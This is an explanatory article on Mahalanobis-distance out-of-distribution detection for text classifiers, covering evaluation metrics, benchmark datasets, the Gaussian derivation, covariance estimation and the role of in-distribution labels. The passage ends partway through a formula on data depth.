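# Mahalanobis-distance out-of-distribution detection for fine-tuned text classifiers, and whether it needs in-distribution labels

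## Rejecting text that a classifier was not trained for

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. It is needed for text classifiers because they assign every text to one of a fixed set of classes, even when none fits. A detector scores each incoming text, and texts with high scores go to a fallback, such as a request to rephrase or a human reader. One well-known family of scores uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. Researchers disagree about how much such a detector depends on class labels for its training texts.

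*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents queries for an assistant that supports 150 intents, which are things a user wants done, such as moving money between accounts or hearing a joke. It also includes queries that fit none of the 150, such as "create a contact labeled mom". Sending a text message is a supported intent, and one of its sample queries is about texting mom. A classifier trained on the 150 intents could plausibly assign the contact query to that intent, and the assistant would then start a message the user didn't ask for.

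Such a wrong answer can come with a high probability. The classifier's last layer computes one number per intent, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{150}$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{150} e^{z_j}}$$

The 150 probabilities sum to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential in the softmax also makes high probabilities easy to reach. If one logit is 5 and the other 149 are 0, the leading intent gets 50 per cent, and raising its logit to 8 gives it 95 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average probability of 91 per cent for the predicted digit.

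One remedy is to add a 151st class for unsupported queries. Larson and colleagues tried this with BERT. With 100 out-of-scope queries in its training data, the classifier caught 40.3 per cent of those in the test set, and with 250 it caught 59.2 per cent, while its accuracy on the supported intents stayed near 97 per cent. More examples would presumably help further, but Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, doubt that anyone can keep collecting them. The training data for supported intents grow as a system gains users, so the OOD examples would have to grow in proportion. Unsupported requests can also be about anything, so a limited sample may not represent them. Many researchers therefore train detectors without OOD examples.

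### From a text to a decision

A modern text classifier has two parts. The encoder, a network such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, turns a text into a vector called its representation, which has 768 entries in the base-size versions. A small classification layer then turns the representation into logits. Encoders are pre-trained to predict hidden words in large text collections, which takes no task labels. Fine-tuning continues the training on in-distribution (ID) data, meaning text of the kind the classifier is supposed to handle. This step usually uses ID labels, the intent or topic attached to each training text, and adjusts the encoder and the classification layer together.

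The detector gives each text $x$ a score $d(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021), the system rejects $x$ if $d(x) \ge \theta$ and otherwise returns the classifier's answer. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) treats such a score as a standard output of an intent model, alongside its confidence in the intent.

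The threshold can be set from ID data alone. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) follows the convention of choosing a threshold that accepts a high share of ID texts, such as 95 per cent. This requires neither OOD examples nor task labels. Larson and colleagues instead tuned a threshold on BERT's softmax probability, using validation data that included 100 out-of-scope queries. Their classifier reached 96.2 per cent accuracy on supported intents and caught 52.3 per cent of out-of-scope queries.

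### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives five ID queries and five OOD queries these scores:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| OOD | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD query scores higher than a random ID query, so random scoring would give 50 per cent on average. The five OOD and five ID queries here form 25 pairs. The OOD queries with scores 5 and 6 each outscore four ID queries, and the other three outscore all five, so the OOD query scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 92 per cent.

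FPR95 is the share of OOD queries that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of ID queries. With only five ID queries, the threshold must accept all five, so it lies just above 7. The detector then wrongly accepts the OOD queries at 5 and 6, and FPR95 is 40 per cent. A single unusual ID query causes both errors. If it had scored 4.5 instead of 7, AUROC would be 100 and FPR95 would be zero.

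Some papers reverse the second measure. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 per cent of OOD queries, then count the ID queries it wrongly rejects, which in the example is one of five, or 20 per cent. Gangal and colleagues use this version. Podolskiy and colleagues report both versions, and for one simple detector the two figures are 43.9 and 31.7 per cent, so FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the measure the same way.

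Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are OOD, and a detector with a perfect ranking uses a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID requests. It catches all 100 OOD requests but also rejects 495 legitimate ones, so five in six rejections are mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve because it changes with the base rate.

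### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, whose distribution is the same for every label. In a film review, words of praise are semantic features and the genre is a background feature. In a semantic shift, the text typically belongs to a class absent from training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. In a background shift, the domain or style changes but the classes stay the same. For example, book reviews may replace film reviews, but "best" still marks a positive one. Both shifts often happen at once, and Arora and colleagues classify these cases by the more prominent shift.

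It is debatable whether a detector should reject text with only a background shift. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short passages from film reviews and ran it on longer reviews from IMDB. Accuracy fell from 93.8 to 92.0 per cent. A detector that rejected every IMDB review would get a perfect score on that pair of data sets, but most of the answers it discarded would be correct.

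This disagreement stems from different definitions of out-of-distribution (OOD) text. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) defines an input as OOD when its true label is not among the training labels. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an input from outside the distribution that generated the training texts, whatever the task. Under the first definition, labels determine which inputs are OOD even if the detector never sees a label.

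"Near" and "far" describe how hard OOD data is to detect, and their definitions also vary. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, defines them by distance from the training set, where near samples are the ones easily confused with ID data. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for images, near OOD has only semantic shift, while far OOD also has an obvious change of domain. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023), Baran, Baran and colleagues sorted text by human intuition. For a classifier of news headlines, they counted unseen news topics and tweets as near, and film and restaurant reviews as far. Tweets would probably count as far under the *OpenOOD* definition, because their style differs plainly from that of headlines. Yang and colleagues add "adjacent" OOD, where the inputs overlap heavily with the ID data but the labels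 differ.

### The test sets

Six data sets recur in the experiments on text.

- **CLINC150** is the collection by Larson and colleagues, with 15,000 ID training queries, 100 per intent, and a test set of 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD queries.
- **ROSTD**, from Gangal and colleagues, adds about 4,590 OOD sentences to an existing set of requests about matters such as alarms and the weather, with 12 ID classes or, in a coarser version, 3.
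- **SNIPS** has 7 intents and no OOD queries of its own, so experimenters hold out some of the intents and average over several random choices.
- **SST** consists of sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels (SST-2 is the two-class version), and the OOD texts come from other corpora.
- **20 Newsgroups** holds nearly 20,000 posts on 20 topics; experimenters either hold out topics or bring in other corpora as OOD.
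- **NewsCategory**, which Misra (2022), in *News Category Dataset*, describes, contains about 210,000 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2022, and experimenters usually split it by topic.

OOD benchmarks are not all equally hard. Crowd workers wrote both the ID and the OOD queries in CLINC150, so the two are similar in style. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) still evaluates on its 5,500 test queries, although some of the labels are wrong. Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for today's weather forecast marked as OOD even though weather is a supported intent. When the OOD texts come from another corpus, a cue as crude as length can be enough to separate them. In the data of Baran and colleagues, news headlines average about 10 words and IMDB reviews 231. Arora and colleagues also object that such pairs often mix tasks, which rarely happens in practice because users typically know what a system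 is for.

### Rival scores

The usual baseline is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability (MSP). The OOD score is one minus the probability of the predicted class. MSP can work even when OOD inputs receive high probabilities, because detection depends only on how inputs are ranked. The digit classifier gave random noise a probability of 91 per cent, but it gave real digits higher probabilities, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90. MSP needs a trained classifier, and therefore ID labels.

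Nearest-neighbour scores use the representation instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun et al., 2022) scales every representation to length one and measures the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training example. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, whereas the usual Mahalanobis score, which is the distance to the nearest class mean, assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution. However, the system must store individual training examples and compare each input with them, which *ReMaD* (2026) gives as a reason to avoid the method for large data sets. Computing the distance requires no labels, though the encoder may have been trained with them.

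Gangal and colleagues brought a third kind of score to text, the likelihood ratio of two language models. One model, $L$, learns to predict the words of the ID texts. The other, $L_{bg}$, learns from the same texts after random words have replaced about half of the originals, so that it picks up mainly superficial regularities. The score is

$$d(x) = -\log \frac{L(x)}{L_{bg}(x)}$$

The division is there because plain likelihood can be high for an OOD sentence made of common words and phrases. Neither model needs labels, but Gangal and colleagues got their best results from a variant in which $L$ also learns from each sentence's class.

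### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Gangal and colleagues put "unsupervised" in their title because their detectors train without OOD examples. Podolskiy and colleagues use the word in the same sense, although most of the detectors they compare rely on ID labels. These include MSP and their main Mahalanobis score, which computes a mean for each intent using an encoder fine-tuned with intent labels. Xu and colleagues use "unsupervised" to mean that the detector has no ID labels, and they start by discarding the intent labels of the CLINC150 training queries.

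Both papers report AUROC on CLINC150 with the same 15,000 training queries and the same number of ID and OOD test queries, and in both the best detector combines RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distances. Podolskiy and colleagues reach 98.4 and Xu and colleagues 84.4, which means that their detectors misorder 1.6 and 15.6 per cent of ID–OOD pairs respectively. However, the papers use "unsupervised" in different senses. The first detector had 15,000 intent labels and the second had none, so the gap does not show that the first group simply built a much better detector. Encoder size does not account for the gap either, since with base-size BERT in both papers the best figures are 97.3 and 82.1.

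The 14 points don't measure the value of the labels either, because the two detectors differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues combine distances from all 12 layers of the encoder, and their best version also trains the encoder to distinguish the queries from sentences in books and Wikipedia. On a strict reading of the other meaning, this training is a form of supervision, though they reply that the text carries no information about the OOD queries in the test. Podolskiy and colleagues include one competitor that uses no ID labels, the likelihood ratio, which scores 91.4, halfway between the two detectors.

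*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids the word's ambiguity by grouping methods according to the data they require: OOD data, ID labels but no OOD data, or neither. It correctly places Podolskiy and colleagues' method in the second group and Xu and colleagues' in the third. It also places the likelihood ratio in the second group, which is right for the variant that uses class labels but not for the plain version, which doesn't use them.

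A single entry for in-distribution (ID) labels also doesn't show whether a method uses them to train the encoder, to compute the class means, or both. Uppaal and colleagues call their detector "zero-shot" because they do not fine-tune the encoder, but they compute the class means for their Mahalanobis score from labelled texts. Podolskiy and colleagues test a variant that uses a single mean for all ID texts, but its encoder has already been trained with the labels.

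## How the Mahalanobis score is computed and where labels enter it

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the form of the Mahalanobis score that most later detectors use. The paper works with image classifiers, but its formulas apply to any vector, including the representation of a text. The method starts from a classifier trained with labels and uses the same labels again to find the centre of each class.

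### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Let $h$ be the representation of an input $x$, a vector with $D$ entries. The method assumes that the representations of class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$. It also assumes that all $K$ classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the representations spread in each direction. The density of class $k$ is then

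$$p(h \mid k) = C \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)\right)$$

where the constant $C$ is the same for every class because $\Sigma$ is. If class $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class for a given representation:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\pi_k \, p(h \mid k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j \, p(h \mid j)}$$

Multiplying out the exponent in the density yields three terms:

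$$-\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \; + \; \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2} \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k$$

The term $-\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ does not depend on the class, so it cancels between numerator and denominator. What remains in the exponent is linear in $h$:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top h + b_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

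This is a softmax layer with weights $w_k$ and biases $b_k$, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. From this, Lee and colleagues infer that the representations inside a trained softmax classifier "might" follow such Gaussians.

The "might" is needed because softmax class probabilities do not imply Gaussian classes. Multiplying each Gaussian density by the same bounded positive function of $h$, then rescaling each to integrate to one, makes the classes non-Gaussian, but the class probabilities are still a softmax with the same weights and only the biases change. Classes of Poisson-distributed counts also lead to a softmax. This matters a lot for OOD detection because a softmax classifier learns only what distinguishes the classes, and any factor common to all of them cancels. That common factor helps determine how rare a representation is among the training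 data, which is what a detector has to estimate.

Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax layer. This is good evidence that the means and the covariance reproduce the boundaries between classes. It is weaker evidence for the Gaussian shape, since the boundaries depend only on the class probabilities.

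Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance implausible. A softmax layer compares a representation with each class through an inner product, which depends largely on direction, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction. Classes that stretch in different directions cannot have the same covariance.

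Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both assumptions on image classifiers and found that they often fail. In one network, the lengths of the representations varied far more than Gaussian classes would allow, and images with short representations got low OOD scores whether they were ID or not. By their measure, the spread of individual classes departed from the shared covariance by 0.26 in that network and by 0.05 in another on which the Mahalanobis score was already known to work well. They propose scaling every representation to length one before fitting. Across 44 networks, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent, though it did not help the network that already fitted the assumptions. So the score can be useful when its assumptions are false, but it tends to do better when they are closer to true.

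### Fitting and scoring

The system estimates the means and the covariance from $N$ labelled training inputs, of which $N_k$ have the label $k$:

$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} h_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} (h_i - \hat\mu_k)(h_i - \hat\mu_k)^\top$$

The label $y_i$ appears in both formulas, because the covariance measures the spread around each input's own class mean. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

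$$d(x) = \min_{k} \, (h - \hat\mu_k)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h - \hat\mu_k)$$

Each distance equals minus two times the logarithm of the class density, plus a constant, so a high score means that the input is improbable under every class. The constant is the same for every class because the classes share a covariance matrix. If each class had its own, the constants would differ and the detector would have to compare full log-likelihoods, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out.

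For a text classifier the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every ID training text through the encoder and keep its representation.
2. Average the representations that have the same label, which gives $K$ class means.
3. Subtract from each representation the mean of its class, and compute the covariance of the differences.
4. Invert the covariance matrix.
5. For a new text, compute the representation and its squared distance to each of the $K$ means, and keep the smallest.
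6. Reject the text if this distance reaches the threshold.

Steps 2 and 3 need labels. Scoring a new text doesn't even need the classifier's prediction, because the minimum runs over all classes.

The procedure needs little memory or computation. With the 150 intents of CLINC150 and a base-size encoder ($D = 768$), the system stores 115,200 numbers for the means and 589,824 for the inverse covariance. A nearest-neighbour detector would store 11.5 million for the 15,000 training queries. Fitting takes one pass over the training texts and no gradient steps. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), a study of image classifiers, the Mahalanobis score added about 1.4 per cent to the time needed to extract the representations. Memory and computation rise steeply with $D$, since the covariance has $D^2$ entries and the time to invert it grows roughly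 with $D^3$. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating a covariance takes up to a few minutes in 10,000 dimensions, and that the time increases abruptly beyond that. Text encoders, with 768 or 1,024 dimensions, are well below this range.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that representations have only two entries and that there are two classes of equal size, with means $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ and the shared covariance

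$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each class is a flat, wide cloud, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. Point A, at $(3, 0.5)$, lies just above the centre of the right-hand class. Point B, at $(0, 0)$, lies halfway between the classes. Their Mahalanobis scores are

$$d(A) = \frac{0^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 25, \qquad d(B) = \frac{3^2}{1} + \frac{0^2}{0.01} = 9$$

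| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance to the nearest mean | 0.25 | 9 |
| Mahalanobis score | 25 | 9 |
| Highest softmax probability | over 99.99% | 50% |

B is much farther from the class mean than A by Euclidean distance, but A has the higher Mahalanobis score. Although A is only half a unit from the mean, that is five standard deviations in a direction in which the class hardly varies. If the classes are Gaussian, about 1 per cent of ID points score above 9 (B's score) and about 4 in a million score above 25 (A's score). A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID points would be about 6, so the detector would reject both A and B.

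The last row of the table comes from the softmax formula above. The weights are $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, so the classifier ignores the vertical coordinate. This is reasonable for classification because the two classes have the same vertical distribution, but as a result MSP flags B, where the classes are equally likely, and gives A almost full confidence.

### Why low-variance directions weigh so much

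The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Let $u_1, \dots, u_D$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ be the variances along them. The squared distance to class $k$ is then a sum over these axes:

$$(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\left(u_i^\top (h - \mu_k)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

For ID inputs of class $k$, the numerator averages $\lambda_i$, so each direction contributes 1 on average, and the terms for 768 entries sum to 768 on average. A direction with 0.001% of the total variance therefore counts as much as the direction with the most variance. An OOD input can get a high score by deviating slightly in many of these low-variance directions.

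Kamoi and Kobayashi checked whether OOD images do this. They used a ResNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The OOD images were photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The representations had 512 entries, and the nine directions with the highest variance explained about 70 per cent of the spread around the class means. A Mahalanobis score from these nine directions alone had an AUROC of 88.1, compared with 94.1 for the other 503 directions alone and 93.9 for the full score.

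The low-variance directions contributed little to classification. In a separate test on the total spread of the representations, a classifier that used only the nine highest-variance directions was 94.1 per cent accurate, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the remaining 503 was 20.5 per cent accurate. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score relies mostly on information the classifier does not use, and that its derivation from the softmax does not explain its success well. If they are right, it is unclear how much the class means contribute. They also propose a marginal score that uses a single mean for all ID data.

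This pattern does not hold for every encoder. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the score for a range of image encoders using only the directions with the highest or the lowest variance. One encoder did best with mainly the low-variance directions. Some needed only a few of the high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

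### Input perturbation and the sum over layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the score, and the results for which the method became known include both. Input perturbation changes each image slightly before scoring it. If $\hat{k}$ is the nearest class, the new image is

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \, (h-\hat\mu_{\hat k})^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h-\hat\mu_{\hat k})\right)$$

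Each pixel value changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the representation closer to the class mean. This lowers every image's score, but in the experiments it made ID and OOD images easier to tell apart.

The other refinement uses several layers of the network. Each chosen layer $\ell$ gets its own class means, covariance and score $d_\ell$, and the final score is a weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell d_\ell(x)$. Earlier layers retain details of the input that the last layer has discarded, and these can reveal an OOD image. Lee and colleagues tested each refinement with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the OOD data:

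| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.92 |
| with input perturbation | 98.30 |
| with the sum over layers | 98.37 |
| with both | 99.14 |

The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from a logistic regression, which needs both ID and OOD examples. Lee and colleagues fitted it on a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from SVHN, the OOD data set used in the test, and chose $\varepsilon$ on the same images. The detector that reached 99.14 was therefore tuned on labelled examples of the kind of input it was meant to detect. The bare score reached 93.92 without using any OOD images.

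Because OOD examples may not be available, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with ID images that had small adversarial changes, designed to mislead the classifier. The AUROC on SVHN was then 95.5, still above that of the bare score. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as the ID data, the AUROC fell from 98.4 to 84.4. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the original detector on one OOD set and tested it on others. A CIFAR-100 detector tuned on SVHN had an AUROC of 43.4, worse than chance, on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. On the same photographs, it reached 98.2 when tuned on LSUN itself and 98.4 when tuned on a third set, TinyImageNet. Weights tuned on one OOD set can therefore work on another, but there is no way to know in advance whether they will without examples from the new set.

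According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since switched to using only the last layer before the logits. This removes the layer weights, which were the main reason OOD examples were needed.

### Too many dimensions and too few texts

A covariance matrix for a 768-entry vector has 295,296 distinct values to estimate from the training texts. The practical reason for sharing one matrix across classes is that all the training texts can be used to estimate it. CLINC150 has 15,000 training queries in total but only 100 per intent, which is far too few to estimate a separate matrix for each intent.

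Even with more inputs than dimensions, the estimate fits the training data too closely. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew training and test points from the same Gaussian and found that the test points lay further from the fitted model. For a single class, the average squared distance is $D$ for the training points and roughly $D \cdot N/(N-D)$ for new ones. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, these averages are 2,000 and about 3,300. The score therefore can't separate OOD inputs at a moderate distance from new ID inputs. In one simulation with 2,000 dimensions and two classes of 1,000 training points each, the Mahalanobis score was no better than chance, while a detector based on the local density of points had an AUROC above 80. For CLINC150 and a base-size encoder, the same calculation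 makes the average squared distance only about 8 per cent larger for new texts, if the classes are Gaussian. A threshold set on the training texts would still reject too many ID texts, which is a reason to set it on held-out ones.

The covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Sixty texts vary around their mean in at most 59 directions, so in a 768-dimensional space the estimated variance is zero in at least 709 directions. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and gives the other directions a weight of zero. The detector therefore misses any movement in those directions, even though all such movement should count as suspicious. In the two-dimensional example, if all training points lay on the horizontal axis, the estimated vertical variance would be zero, the pseudo-inverse would ignore the vertical coordinate,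 and A would score 0 instead of 25.

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* shows how much the covariance estimate matters for text. The paper tests a RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on five texts for each of the 12 intents in ROSTD. With the covariance computed from those 60 texts, the AUROC was 85.0. With the same encoder and the covariance computed from all 30,000 or so training texts, it rose to 98.9, close to the 99.8 of a detector that used the full data throughout. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 texts. The encoder had thus learned enough from 60 labelled texts, and the low AUROC was mainly due to the covariance estimate. The paper's covariance formula subtracts the mean of all texts instead of the class means, so the additional texts did not need labels if the experiment followed that formula.

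Where extra texts are unavailable, the usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha \, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D} \, I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/D$ is the average variance over all directions. Shrinkage moves every variance towards this average, so none remains zero and the matrix has an inverse. The weight $\alpha$ can be a fixed number. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that estimates the best value from the data, and *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses it to detect anomalous images. A cruder option keeps only the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$, the variance of each entry, and sets the rest to zero. The few-shot experiments compared these options with five training texts per intent, averaging over 20 random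 training sets:

| Data set | Training texts | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage ($\alpha = 0.1$) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

With few texts, the uncorrected Mahalanobis score performs much worse than MSP, but either correction makes it slightly better than MSP. On CLINC150 the correction makes little difference, and with ten texts per intent shrinkage no longer has an advantage there.

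Shrinkage can also make the detector worse, as the two-dimensional example shows. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the variances change from 1 and 0.01 to about 0.95 and 0.06. The score of A drops from 25 to 4.2 and that of B rises from 9 to 9.5, so B now scores higher than A. This is a correction if the small variance was an accident of a small sample, but if the variance was real, the detector has become less sensitive to A without any benefit.

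Dimension reduction makes the same problem worse. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features* applies principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the highest variance. It retains 99.5 per cent of the variance, which sometimes removes 90 per cent of the dimensions. But the discarded directions contributed most to detection in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. In the example, the horizontal coordinate accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance when the gap between the two classes is included, so this rule would drop the vertical coordinate and A would score 0.

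Simpler distances sometimes detect OOD data better than the Mahalanobis distance. Maciejewski and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean had an AUROC of 87.4, against 78.2 for the Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance. When the OOD data was random noise, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 100 against 98.8. No version of the distance was best in all their tests.

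### Three uses of labels

In-distribution labels can be used in two places in a Mahalanobis detector. They can be used to train the encoder, which determines where the representations lie, and to group the training texts so that each class gets its own mean. Grouping also changes the covariance, which measures spread around the class means if there are several and around the overall mean if there is only one. Wrong labels can harm both the encoder and the grouping, and Lee and colleagues' test with randomly relabelled images affects both at once.

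The two uses are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | One mean per class | One mean for all ID data |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder trained with ID labels** | Lee and colleagues; Podolskiy and colleagues, main score | Kamoi and Kobayashi; Podolskiy and colleagues, variant |
| **Encoder not trained with ID labels** | Uppaal and colleagues | Xu and colleagues; *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* |

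The rows separate detectors by how they use labels for the encoder, and the columns by how they use labels for the statistics. Only the bottom right cell is label-free. The main detectors of Podolskiy and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues are in opposite corners, so the gap between their CLINC150 results combines both effects. An experiment can separate these effects only by changing one use of labels at a time and keeping everything else fixed.

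The bottom row is easier to define for text than for images because BERT and RoBERTa are pre-trained without task labels. Many image encoders are pre-trained to classify a large labelled dataset, which may include the classes of the in-distribution data.

Some systems do not fit neatly into one cell. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) groups the training data by predicted class, so no true label enters the means or the covariance. But the model learned to predict those classes from labels, so labels still influence the statistics indirectly. Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of the classes in CIFAR-100, then added the other half by computing a mean for each new class and updating the covariance, without retraining the network. For the new classes, labels therefore entered the statistics but not the encoder. This method scored 40.0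 per cent on a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, against 32.7 per cent for a softmax layer retrained on the new classes.

Labels can also define what counts as OOD. This third use concerns the task and the test set, so it applies equally to all four cells. If the designers of CLINC150 added an intent for creating contacts, the query "create a contact labeled mom" would become ID. A label-free detector's score for that query would change only if texts for the new intent were added to its training data.

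## From image classifiers to fine-tuned text classifiers

Xu, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, applied class-conditional Gaussians to intent detection. They fit one to the representations of each intent (Gaussian discriminant analysis) and scored a new query by its distance from the intents. They wanted to avoid the overconfidence of softmax probabilities. The method needs labelled ID queries but no OOD queries. They tried both Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, and the method consistently outperformed the baselines on four benchmark data sets. *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) called it the state of the art and adopted it as its main detector.

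Podolskiy and colleagues kept the core of the image method, using Lee and colleagues' formulas for the class means, the shared covariance and the distance to the nearest mean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on large language models, follows the same procedure with two classes, safe and unsafe.

### What had to change for text

Input perturbation did not carry over to text because a word cannot be changed by a small amount, as a pixel value can. It can only be replaced with another word. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) considers such perturbations unsuitable for text for this reason. A detector could instead shift the continuous vectors that represent words inside the encoder, but the result would no longer correspond to any text.

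*Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (2021) reports that the lower and upper layers of intent classifiers are quite different, and that a direct sum over layers makes detection much worse. The paper interprets Lee and colleagues' results to mean that the score needs at least one of the two refinements to work well, so it designs a new multi-layer score for BERT. But Podolskiy and colleagues got excellent results on text with neither refinement.

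Text also requires choosing how to represent the input as a single vector, which image classifiers usually settle in their architecture. A text encoder produces one vector per token (a word or part of a word), but the detector needs one for the whole text. *AP-OOD* (2026) cites the sequential nature of language as one reason image methods do not transfer easily. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. *AdaptiveGuard* averages the vectors of all tokens from the second-to-last layer. Podolskiy and colleagues do not specify the token or the layer, though later papers describe their method as using the last layer.

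Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, tested how much the choice of layer matters. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on four classification tasks and used eight data sets as OOD text. They compared the Mahalanobis score with a statistic called data depth, which measures how central a point is in a cloud. For many random directions $u$, the detector finds the share of training texts on either side of the new text and averages the smaller share:

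$$\text{depth}(h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min\left( \text{share of } i \text{ with } u_j^\top h_i \le u_j^\top h, \;\; \text{share of } i \text{ with } u_j^\top h_i > u_j^\top h \right)$$

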